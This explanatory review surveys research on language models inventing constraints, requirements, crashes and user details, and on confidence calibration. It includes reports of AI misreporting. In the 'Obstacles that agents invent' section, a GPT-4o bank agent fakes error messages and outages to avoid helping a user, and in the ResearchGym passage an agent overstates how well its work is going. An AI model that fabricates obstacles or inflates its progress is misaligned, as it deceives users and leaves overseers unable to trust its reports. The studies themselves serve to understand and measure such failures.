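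Heyman and Zylberberg's main problem set had 500 graphs, each with eight vertices and four available colours, and 306 of them had a solution. The researchers gave each model two versions of every problem, one with numbered vertices and one about friends and shirts, and repeated each version five times. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. The researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and Grok at two.

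Error rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10 percent of the solvable problems wrong in the numbered version and more than 20 percent in the version about friends. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors on the numbered version. In 2,500 attempts at the version about friends, o3-mini made 2 errors and Grok made 5.

For almost every model, the most common error was calling a solvable problem impossible. Invented edges would produce this pattern, since an extra edge can remove solutions but never add them. Forgotten edges would instead lead a model to offer colourings that break the rules. Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, which are hard to detect in a text, but they infer from the pattern of errors that forgotten edges are much less common than invented ones.

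To find invented edges, the researchers wrote programs that searched the models' text for claims that an edge existed, then checked the apparently false claims by hand. The programs will have missed some invented edges, so the rates are approximate lower bounds. The researchers could search the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, Claude and Grok. For Gemini and high-effort o3-mini, they could search only the explanations given with the answers, and they did this only where the model had wrongly answered "impossible". They did not search the responses of o1-mini or lower-effort o3-mini, because their explanations were not detailed enough.

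An invented edge in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg checked whether each false answer of "impossible" would have been correct if the invented edges had been real. In the party example, it would have been. The table gives the results they report as counts, including the lowest share for the eight-vertex problems.

| Model | Problems | False "impossible" answers that invented edges would make correct |
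|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 8 vertices, friends | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 vertices, numbered | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, high effort | 12 vertices, numbered | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort | 8 vertices, numbered | 17 of 143 (12%) |

Invented edges account for most of these errors by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, but the paper's title overstates their role for Grok at low effort. About seven in eight of Grok's false "impossible" answers at that setting either had another cause or involved invented edges that the search missed.

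A trace may not show how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that depended only on the final answers. They had noticed that models tended to invent edges between the last vertices in the list, most often between vertices 6 and 7, or George and Heather in the other version. They generated 400 solvable graphs with many edges, then another 400 with the same numbers of edges. Each graph in the second set lacked an edge between 6 and 7, and adding that edge would make the graph impossible to colour.

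For almost every model, the error rate rose from the original solvable problems to the graphs with many edges, and rose again for the graphs that targeted the 6–7 edge. This is good evidence that the invented edges cause errors. General difficulty doesn't look like a sufficient explanation, although the targeted graphs probably have fewer solutions and so may be harder. In a separate test that held the number of edges constant, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both tended to make fewer errors on graphs that were harder to colour one vertex at a time.

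The problem returned on larger graphs for the two strongest performers, high-effort Grok and high-effort o3-mini. With 12 vertices and six colours, Grok invented edges considerably more often than with eight vertices, although both models' error rates were still no more than a few percent. Newer models have since replaced all six models, and may show the same weakness only on even larger graphs.

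This error predates reasoning models. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to check 100 correct graph colourings, and it accepted only two. In 72 cases it claimed an edge that the graph did not contain, and in 29 it misstated the colour of a vertex. Typically it claimed that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour, which would make the colouring wrong.

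Across 500 colourings, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones (4.2%) and 25 of the 382 that contained errors or used more colours than necessary (6.5%). Strictness alone does not explain these results, because GPT-4 was slightly less likely to accept a correct colouring than an incorrect one.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati also had GPT-4 propose colourings, criticise them and revise them for up to 15 rounds. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of 100 graphs, but as critic it never recognised one as correct, and in 39 of those cases it invented a clash. Only one final answer was correct, compared with 16 when GPT-4 answered once without criticism. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), covered graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and planning. GPT-4 again often rejected valid solutions, and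 its self-criticism made results worse in almost every domain.

### Additions to software designs

Software design is closer to code review than graph colouring is, because written requirements usually leave a lot open. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 20 exercises in drawing UML class diagrams and annotated the 60 reasoning traces by hand. A class diagram shows the kinds of things a program will represent, called classes, with their properties and the relations between them.

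They used a strict rule, under which every element that the model commits to needs an explicit passage in the exercise to justify it. Their examples include three kinds of unsupported addition:

- An exercise about a film shop describes customers, subscriptions and orders. The model adds a class for suppliers and another for restocking orders.
- An exercise about a doctor's office mentions "new patient information". The model specifies a date of birth and a gender, and chooses a data type for each.
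- An exercise describes a project that uses requirements and produces a system. The model represents both as parts of the project, using a relation which implies that they can't exist without it.

A placeholder such as "type TBD" does not count as an error under this rule, because it leaves the gap visible for someone else to fill.

Departures from the exercise, which also include missed requirements, made up 30.9 percent of the hallucinations in DeepSeek-R1's traces. Invented details were the largest group, at 15.0 percent of all hallucinations. Rahmanian and colleagues then annotated 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where departures from the exercise made up 56.7 percent of the hallucinations.

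Part of that increase comes from a steep fall in other errors, particularly mismatches between the model's plan and its final diagram. However, the published figures work out to about 2.2 departures from the exercise per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and about 3.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer model became much better at drawing what it had planned, but its plans apparently didn't match the user's description any better. The comparison is rough because it uses only 20 traces from the newer model, and the older model ran at lower temperatures.

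In its traces, DeepSeek-R1 often quoted the exercise accurately and then drew a conclusion that the quotation did not support. In the project exercise, for example, it quoted a sentence about work products being created and updated throughout the project, and presented this as the reason for making them parts of the project. The quotation can make the decision look grounded, so a reader has to check whether the conclusion follows, as well as whether the words appear in the exercise.

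Exercises with higher complexity scores had fewer departures from the text (a rank correlation of −0.375). The score uses only counts of words and sentences, so in practice models added or missed less when the description was longer. Short descriptions may leave more gaps, but Rahmanian and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The 60 traces come from only 20 exercises, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate cases would be.

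### Claims about users

Models also fill gaps when they describe people. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models on MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 fictional users. The model sees only three facts about each user, for example that they are a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing at the weekend and have a cat. It then performs six tasks for the user, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile.

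Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims from the responses into four categories:

- Grounded claims restate one of the three facts.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step beyond them.
- Stereotyped claims rely on the user's occupation or social group, such as the claim that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts.

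Sun and colleagues count stereotyped and fabricated claims as going beyond the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of such claims, at 35.1 percent, and Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 48.7 percent. On average, 31.1 percent of claims were fabricated and 10.5 percent were stereotyped. A human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and for 95 percent of them agreed with the judge on whether the claim went beyond the evidence.

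The tasks account for some of this. The system prompt instructed the models to be "specific and personalized", and in one task the user asked what the model thought their home looked like. Any useful answer has to be a guess, which the user has invited. But the judge had instructions to count such claims as unsupported even when the task required them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rates an upper bound for such tasks.

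The home description had the highest rate, at 57.8 percent, and the birthday gift had the lowest, at 27.0 percent. The gift result is probably more informative because a model can choose a gift using only the stated hobbies. The letter of recommendation had a rate of 48.2 percent, largely because models invented achievements to suit the form.

When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer, and to mark each claim as stated or inferred, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the claims incorrect. The comparison is not exact, because an unsupported claim can be correct by luck. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that models can often separate facts from guesses when asked to, but do not reliably do so while writing something else.

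Asking a model to audit its finished response was less reliable. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0 percent of its own claims as going beyond the evidence, while the judge flagged 48.7 percent. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2 percent of its claims, while the judge flagged 43.1 percent. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them, but the correlation is uncertain with so few models.

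### Missing and unusual information

A request can also depend on an input that is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes models answering questions about images that nobody had supplied. Asked what language a newspaper was in, Gemini-3-Pro answered Spanish and cited mastheads such as "El País", while Gemini-3-Pro-Low answered Chinese and quoted invented Chinese phrases. Three models given the same empty input variously identified Saturn, Mars and the Moon. The responses began with phrases such as "Based on the image provided".

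Here the question implies that an image exists, and the models accept this and make up its contents. They should point out that the image is missing. Individual examples like these can't show how often models fail to do so. A code reviewer faces a milder version of the problem when a function depends on code the reviewer hasn't seen.

Familiar assumptions may also override unusual information that the user supplied. MirageBench offers indirect and mixed evidence on this. A third of its fictional users, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively, defy stereotypes. All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about these users than about stereotypical ones, with pooled rates of 37.0 and 44.8 percent respectively. Unusual details therefore seem to have made the models guess somewhat less.

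In a small test of memory over eight rounds of conversation, however, models kept their guesses despite evidence against them. GPT-5.5 inferred in the second round that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept this in its notes alongside the user's own statements, even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. The test covered only two users, and its prompt discouraged deletions but permitted them when a new message directly contradicted an entry.

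### Constraints that models overlook

The opposite error is to miss a constraint that is present. In one of Rahmanian and colleagues' examples, the exercise describes tables "made up of rows and columns", but the model plans a class only for rows. A code reviewer making this kind of error could wrongly accept code because it was never checked against the missed requirement.

Wang and colleagues measured a version of this error in their contract study. Five models translated clauses and claims into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tested whether each claim followed. The models also judged the claims themselves, using the formulas. In 0.7 to 4.4 percent of cases, the solver correctly found that a clause implied or contradicted a claim and the model did not. Wang and colleagues call this "implicit constraint blindness",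 because the constraint was present in the formulas and the model failed to apply it.

Those percentages do not show that overlooking constraints is rarer than inventing them, because they exclude every case that the solver got wrong. The models' answers when they read the original text give a better comparison:

| Model | Neutral claim judged to follow | Implied claim judged neutral |
|---|---|---|
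| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 4.2% |

The percentages are shares of all examples. Every model supplied a missing assumption more often than it missed an implication, but neutral claims were also the most common type, so the models had more chances to add an assumption.

When the models worked from formulas, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted toward overlooking constraints. It judged implied claims neutral in 26.2 percent of examples and neutral claims implied in only 2.9 percent. GPT-OSS-120B shifted the same way, but the other three models still more often read too much into a clause. The form of the task can therefore change whether a model more often adds constraints or overlooks them.

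Translating the contracts into logic also introduced new constraints. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the agreement, neither of which was in the clause. The prompt had asked the models to write out the background assumptions that a contract relies on, so adding some was part of the task. But a solver treats every formula it receives as true, so a doubtful assumption has the same force as the contract's own words.

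### Are added requirements sometimes good judgement?

A competent professional might add some of the requirements that researchers count as invented. The film-shop exercise, for instance, includes the sentence "When a movie is not available it is ordered." The shop must order the film from someone, so a designer could reasonably add a supplier. Similarly, almost any patient record will include a date of birth. Rahmanian and colleagues' rule counts both additions as errors because no passage explicitly supports them, but a client might welcome them in a first draft.

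The contract study supports this objection too. Under a strict reading, many sound legal inferences counted as unsupported, and trained annotators often disagreed about which inferences were supported. Jin and Chen's shortest task descriptions may present the same problem, so some rejections classed as added requirements could reflect sensible concerns about input that the descriptions don't mention.

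The objection cannot explain errors on points that the text settles. No professional convention makes George and Heather friends when a complete list of friendships does not include theirs. Professional judgement also cannot justify GPT-4 misstating vertex colours given in the prompt. Jin and Chen found similar errors in code review, where about a quarter of the false rejections they counted involved boundary mistakes that the code did not contain or requirements that the model had misread.

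The graph-colouring studies show that models can enforce constraints with no basis at all, but not how many of the added requirements in code review are equally baseless. A model that invents a friendship between the last two people on a list has probably made a different kind of mistake from one that requires a function to check its input. Checking input is common and often useful, whereas there is no reason to assume the friendship. Finding out how many of the code review requirements are baseless would mean asking the people who wrote the specifications what they wanted.

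Even a sensible added requirement doesn't justify judging that the code fails its specification. A professional who thinks a function should validate its input can accept the function and recommend the check, or ask the client whether invalid input can occur. Jin and Chen's yes-or-no prompt allowed neither response, but a model answering their explanation prompt could have accepted the code and mentioned the possible problem.

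## Why do models predict runtime failures that do not happen?

Some of the false rejections that Jin and Chen collected happened because a model predicted a crash that no permitted input would cause. A model can make this mistake by reasoning incorrectly about what the program does, or by assuming something about code or input that it was not shown.

### What a justified crash claim needs

A claim that code will crash needs three things:

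- an input that the specification allows
- a path by which execution reaches the failing line with that input
- an error that the line then raises.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, apply a similar standard to some of the faults in their study. They count such a fault as real only if some input meets the program's stated assumptions and still produces a result that violates a stated requirement.

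The claim that the earlier function, `sum(xs)/len(xs)`, crashes on an empty list is right about the path and the error, whatever the specification. The function has only one line, so execution reaches the division, and dividing by the list's length of 0 raises an error in Python. But if the specification asks for the mean of a "non-empty list of numbers", an empty list isn't an allowed input, so the claim doesn't identify a bug.

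Without that word, the claim passes, but it still doesn't show that the code is wrong, because the user may want an error. Python's `statistics.mean`, for example, raises one when given no data.

A crash prediction can also be wrong because the input never reaches the failing line, or because the operation doesn't raise an error. If the function began with `if not xs: return 0`, an empty list would never reach the division. A reviewer might warn that `xs[:3]` will crash on a list of two numbers, but Python returns both numbers, although the similar-looking `xs[2]` would raise an error.

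Running the code can settle the path and the error, but not whether the specification allows the input.

### Errors in simulating execution

A model that reviews code without running it has to work out in text what each line does. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested this ability by asking four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) to predict the output of 427 Python programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and 263 were solutions to medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks.

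Each program came with 12 inputs. Five were ordinary, five were edge cases at the limits of what the problem allows, such as an empty string, and two were invalid inputs that made the program raise an error. For the invalid inputs, the model had to recognise the error instead of giving an output. There were 20,496 predictions in total.

Accuracy ranged from about 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input. Error rates calculated from the published counts were 5.9 percent on ordinary inputs and 10.8 percent on edge cases. The edge-case rate matters more for code review, because crash warnings often involve edge cases.

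The researchers then read the traces behind the wrong predictions on ordinary and edge-case inputs, and sorted them into nine categories. The totals below sum their counts across the four models.

| Category | What the model does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gets arithmetic, a count or a conversion wrong | 670 (48%) |
| Indexing | Picks the wrong part of a list or string | 127 (9%) |
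| Misreported output | Works out the right result, then states a different one | 116 (8%) |
| Skipped statements | Leaves out steps that the program performs | 113 (8%) |
| Lack of verification | Reaches a plausible conclusion without a necessary check | 99 (7%) |
| Misread input | Gets the input or its length wrong | 97 (7%) |
| Control flow | Misjudges whether a condition holds or a loop continues | 89 (6%) |
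| Built-in functions | Misjudges what one of Python's own functions does | 55 (4%) |
| Hallucination | Gives a result unconnected to the execution, such as an invented error | 34 (2%) |

Abdollahi and colleagues write that control flow errors were the second most common type, but their own counts put them seventh.

Several of these mistakes could lead a reviewer to predict a crash that would not happen. In one program, Claude misread `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which tells Python to count down from −11 and stop at 0. Since −11 is already below 0, the range is empty and the loop never runs. Claude took the range to contain every number from −11 to −1, so its trace simulated the loop anyway. A reviewer who made the same mistake could report an error on a line inside the loop, which Python never executes.

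In the paper's example of an invented runtime error, Gemini predicted that a program would end in "Time Limit Exceeded". The program was slow but would have finished with the correct output. Programming-contest sites show this message when a submission takes too long, but ordinary Python has no such limit. Gemini may have carried over a contest rule that did not apply.

Invented errors like this were rare. The hallucination category contains 34 of the 17,080 predictions on ordinary and edge-case inputs, or 0.2 percent, and some of those are invented numbers instead. Other categories may also include false crash predictions, such as those where a miscount led the model to expect an indexing error, but the published counts don't separate them.

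The models missed real errors more often, failing to recognise the problem in 292 of 3,416 cases with invalid inputs, or 8.5 percent. Faulty simulation therefore doesn't seem to give models a strong general tendency to predict crashes.

However, the researchers chose the inputs. A code reviewer has to come up with an input and decide whether the specification allows it, and the study tested neither step. Its results could be consistent with frequent false crash claims in code review if reviewers make most of their mistakes when choosing the input.

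These errors also occurred in simple code. About half of the failures started at basic statements, such as assigning a value to a variable. The programs that caused failures had fewer branches and loops on average than the others. This may be because a short program can still require a lot of careful calculation. In one case, Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100.

Abdollahi and colleagues also report that giving models the results of a tool corrected 58 percent of computation errors, reducing them from 439 to 181. For each error, the researchers found the calculation that the model had got wrong, then wrote and ran a line of Python to do it correctly. They gave the model the correct part of its trace and the right result, and asked it to finish.

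The 58 percent therefore measures how often a model recovered after someone else had found and corrected its mistake. A model working alone would first have to notice which calculation needed checking. Even with the correction, the models sometimes failed to use the correct result properly or made new errors later.

### Code the model cannot see

The programs in that study were complete, but a model reviewing a large project usually sees only part of it. Liu and colleagues point out that a fragment of code can belong to many different programs, so whether a claim about the fragment is true depends on the missing code. They call each way of filling in that code a completion. A completion model is the set of completions that someone treats as admissible, not a kind of language model.

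Their main example is a short function in C. Here it is with different names:

```c
int first(struct Box *b) {
    int *p = b->items;
    memset(b, 0, sizeof(*b));
    return p[0];
}
```

A pointer holds the address of something in memory. The function receives a pointer `b` to a box and makes `p` point to the box's items. It then sets everything in the box to zero and returns the first number at `p`. Does it always return zero?

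The answer depends on the definition of `Box`, which is missing. Suppose the items are 7, 8 and 9.

If the definition contains `int items[3]`, the numbers are stored inside the box. The two pointers `b` and `p` then lead to the same object, so clearing the box also clears the numbers, and the function returns 0.

If the definition says `int *items`, the box contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. Clearing the box erases that address, but `p` has its own copy and the numbers haven't changed, so the function returns 7.

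A model's answer can go wrong in two ways. The model may assume that the numbers are inside the box when the project stores them elsewhere, and its conclusion that the function returns zero follows from that false assumption. Seeing the definition would probably fix this. The model may also correctly assume that the numbers are elsewhere but still conclude that the function returns zero, which is an error of inference that seeing more code wouldn't necessarily fix.

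Liu and colleagues express claims about fragments formally. If M is the set of admissible completions, they interpret a claim that the fragment has a bug as:

∃C ∈ M : C ⊨ bug

This says that there is at least one completion C in M that has the bug. A claim that the fragment is safe has to hold for all of them:

∀C ∈ M : C ⊨ safe

On this reading, a claim that a function has a bug is more likely to be correct when M is larger. If M includes every program that compiles, someone can often make a harmless function fail by writing absurd code around it.

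A developer who receives a bug report wants to know about one program, C\*. Even if C\* is in M, a bug in some member of M might not be in C\*. The claim that some program could fail may therefore be true even when the developer's program does not fail.

Several false vulnerability reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, show the difference. One was about a small function that writes a character to memory without checking whether there is room. The researchers' system could write a program that caused an overflow by giving the function space for one character and calling it twice. But curl's developers rejected the report because, in curl, the code that calls the function checks the space first.

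In another case, the reported problem was a possible overflow when copying text into a 40-character space. The lines just before the copy stop the function if the text is too long, so the overflow could happen only if another function gave the wrong length for the text.

Some reports were true only under quite extreme assumptions. According to one, a check on cookie lifetimes would fail if the current time was large enough. But the time in curl cannot exceed the limit, the largest signed 64-bit number. Liu and colleagues could make the claim true only by assuming that a computer stored the time in a 65-bit number, which the C standard technically allows.

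They conclude that correctness is relative to a completion model, and that a model and a developer who disagree may both be reasoning correctly. This seems right for a code fragment considered by itself, but a report to curl is about the complete program, where the overflow is either possible or not. A reviewer who sees only the function can fairly say that it will overflow if its callers don't check the available space, but doesn't have enough evidence to say without qualification that curl has an overflow.

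Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" mainly for errors of inference. The broader definition used here also includes unqualified claims based on imagined code if nothing in the input or the world supports them, even when the reasoning from that code is valid.

To test their account, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a function and a claim that it had a bug. The model had up to three rounds to write the missing code and find an input that triggered the bug, and the researchers' system ran the result. They tried this on 65 real faults and 27 false claims.

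| Claims | Total | Demonstrated | Demonstrated only with unrealistic assumptions | Not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities in real software | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Rejected reports to curl | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Real faults in programming exercises | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False claims about programming exercises | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Real and false claims are less cleanly separated than they appear. A demonstration of a false claim must rely on something untrue of the original program, so it falls in the "unrealistic" column. Someone who didn't already know which claims were false would see working demonstrations for 58 of the 65 real faults (89 percent) and 11 of the 27 false claims (41 percent). A working demonstration is useful evidence, but its assumptions still need checking.

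When the researchers allowed any surrounding code that compiled, the number of false claims with a demonstration rose from 11 to 19. When they added information about the program's intended use, the number fell to zero. This fits the idea that missing context causes many false reports. However, the researchers wrote this information by hand to rule out the unrealistic demonstrations, for example by stating that times are never negative, so the result doesn't show that a model would find the same facts by reading more of the project.

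The account also doesn't cover every false report. Liu and colleagues started with 49 rejected reports to curl and kept only the 12 that described a specific bug at a specific place in the code. Some of the others referred to places that did not exist, and those reports would be wrong even if the missing context were supplied.

Some unrealistic demonstrations for Python exercises relied on passing a value of the wrong type, which resembles the demand for type checks in the mean function. The HumanEval functions in Jin and Chen's study are small and self-contained, so the missing context is mostly who will call them and with what input. A model that predicts a crash in one of these functions may be assuming input that violates the specification. Jin and Chen's category for imagined runtime failures does not separate this mistake from errors in simulating the code, so it can't show which is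 more common.

### Invented bugs in practice

Invented bugs were already a concern when OpenAI trained models to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes models that receive a question and an answer, quote parts of the answer and comment on possible problems. To test them, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and compared critiques of the code.

The contractors rated each critique on several points, including whether it was comprehensive and whether it contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. A single score would have hidden a trade-off, since a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes only two minor but accurate complaints.

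A developer can confirm a predicted crash with one input that causes it. Properly rejecting a false prediction can take more work, because the developer has to show that no permitted input causes the crash, which may mean checking every place in the project that uses the function. Failing to reproduce the crash a few times isn't enough.

The curl project received many such reports. It had paid people for finding security flaws since April 2019, which gave them a reason to submit anything that might qualify. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that false reports could take a long time to disprove and seriously affected the maintainers' mental health, as quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*.

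According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, the maintainers first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could create a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the project ended its payments in January 2026.

Some of these reports were partly right, and not all were written by AI. In TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), Stenberg describes receiving seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. He says curl ended the payments to discourage poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had produced them. A report can therefore be right about a fault but wrong about its consequences, and the maintainers still have to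 investigate both.

The reports improved soon afterwards, around March 2026 by Stenberg's account, although he still describes the situation as chaotic. This is one maintainer's impression, and better models may not be the only reason, because the end of payments at about the same time may have discouraged some of the worst reports. Still, the earlier flood of false reports no longer reflects what curl receives.

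### Obstacles that agents invent

Models can also claim that a failure has already happened. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking customer-service agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could give out billing information only after checking a one-time password. It also had instructions to stay in character, keep its rules secret and always try to help.

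A user threatened that an agent's connection would "die" unless it gave them the information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message, then returned to normal when the user offered to provide the password. The researchers say no such error existed in the system, and compare the behaviour to an animal playing dead.

This incident is hard to interpret. The memory addresses in the messages contain the letter "w", which cannot appear in a hexadecimal address, so the crash appears to be faked. But the messages also resemble those of a common Python library for retrying failed requests, and the researchers mention that a content filter blocked some of their experimental prompts, which could have caused a real error. The test was uncontrolled, and the crash did not recur in the later experiments.

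Those experiments used simulated bank agents, again based on GPT-4o, and a second model that played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers blocked the action the customer wanted, then gradually removed the honest responses available to the agent, such as admitting it was an AI or referring to a policy.

When honest responses were available, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns, even though some versions of the prompt permitted plausible explanations or hinted at invented ones. It sometimes broke its rules instead, by revealing data or dropping its assigned character.

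The agent began inventing obstacles after the researchers removed the billing data and told it that they would detect any break in character. In one response, it blamed a slow transfer between the customer record system and a "billing module", although its prompt mentioned only a customer record screen with a loading symbol.

The agent invented obstacles in six of eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, in between 1 and 30 turns per session. Four of the eight sessions used a harsher setup, in which the prompt also contained fragments of error messages and forbade the agent to take back earlier claims. The researchers say the agent could satisfy every rule in that setup only by fabricating. Those sessions are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary use. However, the agent also invented obstacles in three of the milder sessions, and in two of those it did so in at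 least five turns.

A separate comparison supports the idea that agents are more likely to invent obstacles when they have no honest way to decline. In the milder setup, agents in four of five simulated bank departments invented obstacles. The exception was the compliance officer, whose role made it natural to say it was not authorised to comment.

These claims and mistaken crash predictions have different causes. A reviewer can wrongly predict a crash because it miscalculates a value or imagines an unlikely caller. The bank agent had no program to analyse, and its statements about outages gave it a reason for not helping that didn't reveal its rules.

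Correct information also had less effect than it should have if the agent were making a simple factual mistake. When the researchers supplied the missing billing figures before the agent had fabricated anything, it used them. When they supplied the figures after three or more turns of invented obstacles, the agent ignored the figures and kept blaming the system. The researchers ran only six such trials, each under different conditions, so the pattern may not be reliable.

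Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour strategic but acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from coincidental fabrication without evidence about the model's internal workings. The experiments show that false excuses became more common as other responses became unavailable, but not that the agent intended to deceive. Other models may behave differently.

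## How far can a model's confidence and explanations be trusted?

A developer who can't easily check a reported crash may judge the report by how confident the model seems and the reasons it gives. Both provide some information, but a confident, well-explained verdict can still be wrong.

### What "confidence" means

Researchers use the word for several different things:

- the probability the model assigns to its answer, which they calculate from its token probabilities
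- the figure the model states, such as "90 percent"
- an assured tone, as in "this will definitely crash".

The probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the confidence it states. A model might give the token "No" a probability of 0.6 and then, when asked how sure it is, write "95 percent". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated figure is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. This is a good reason not to treat the figure as a direct measurement of the model's internal state. The figure can still be useful, because training can bring it closer to the model's actual accuracy.

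Token probabilities work well as a measure of a model's confidence in a one-word answer, but they are harder to interpret for longer answers. A model can word the same explanation in many ways, each with a low probability, so a long answer's low probability may reflect the number of possible wordings rather than doubt.

A model's tone is probably the least reliable guide to whether it can be trusted. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent made its optimistic remarks after changing code or starting a job, before testing anything.

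A study that records only "yes" or "no", such as Jin and Chen's, measures how often a model is wrong but not whether it is overconfident.

### Measuring calibration

*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on models that work with code, points out that a finite test can't check calibration at every exact confidence level. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

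ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60 percent confidence, of which 55 are right:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125

To tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show, researchers subtract overall accuracy from average confidence. Here that gives 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125, so the model is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. This matches the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both groups. If 80 of the second 100 answers had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75. The difference would be zero, suggesting perfect calibration, but the ECE would be 0.20.

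The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. In the original example, the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 55 × 0.16 + 45 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.25. Assigning 50 percent confidence to every answer would give the same score.

The Brier score has a useful property. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is:

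p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90 percent worsens it to 0.25.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. The model in the example was right on 62.5 percent of its answers. If it had stated 62.5 percent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but users couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

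Researchers measure this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The example model scores 0.58, and the model that always assigns 62.5 percent confidence scores 0.5.

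### Stated confidence on questions

OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers. More recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6 percent. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

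Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It can arise without any special tendency to exaggerate. A model whose stated confidence is always 80 percent will be overconfident on questions it gets right 30 percent of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95 percent of the time. The size of a model's overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

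To control difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2 percent chance of being within one year, but the real chance was 9.6 percent.

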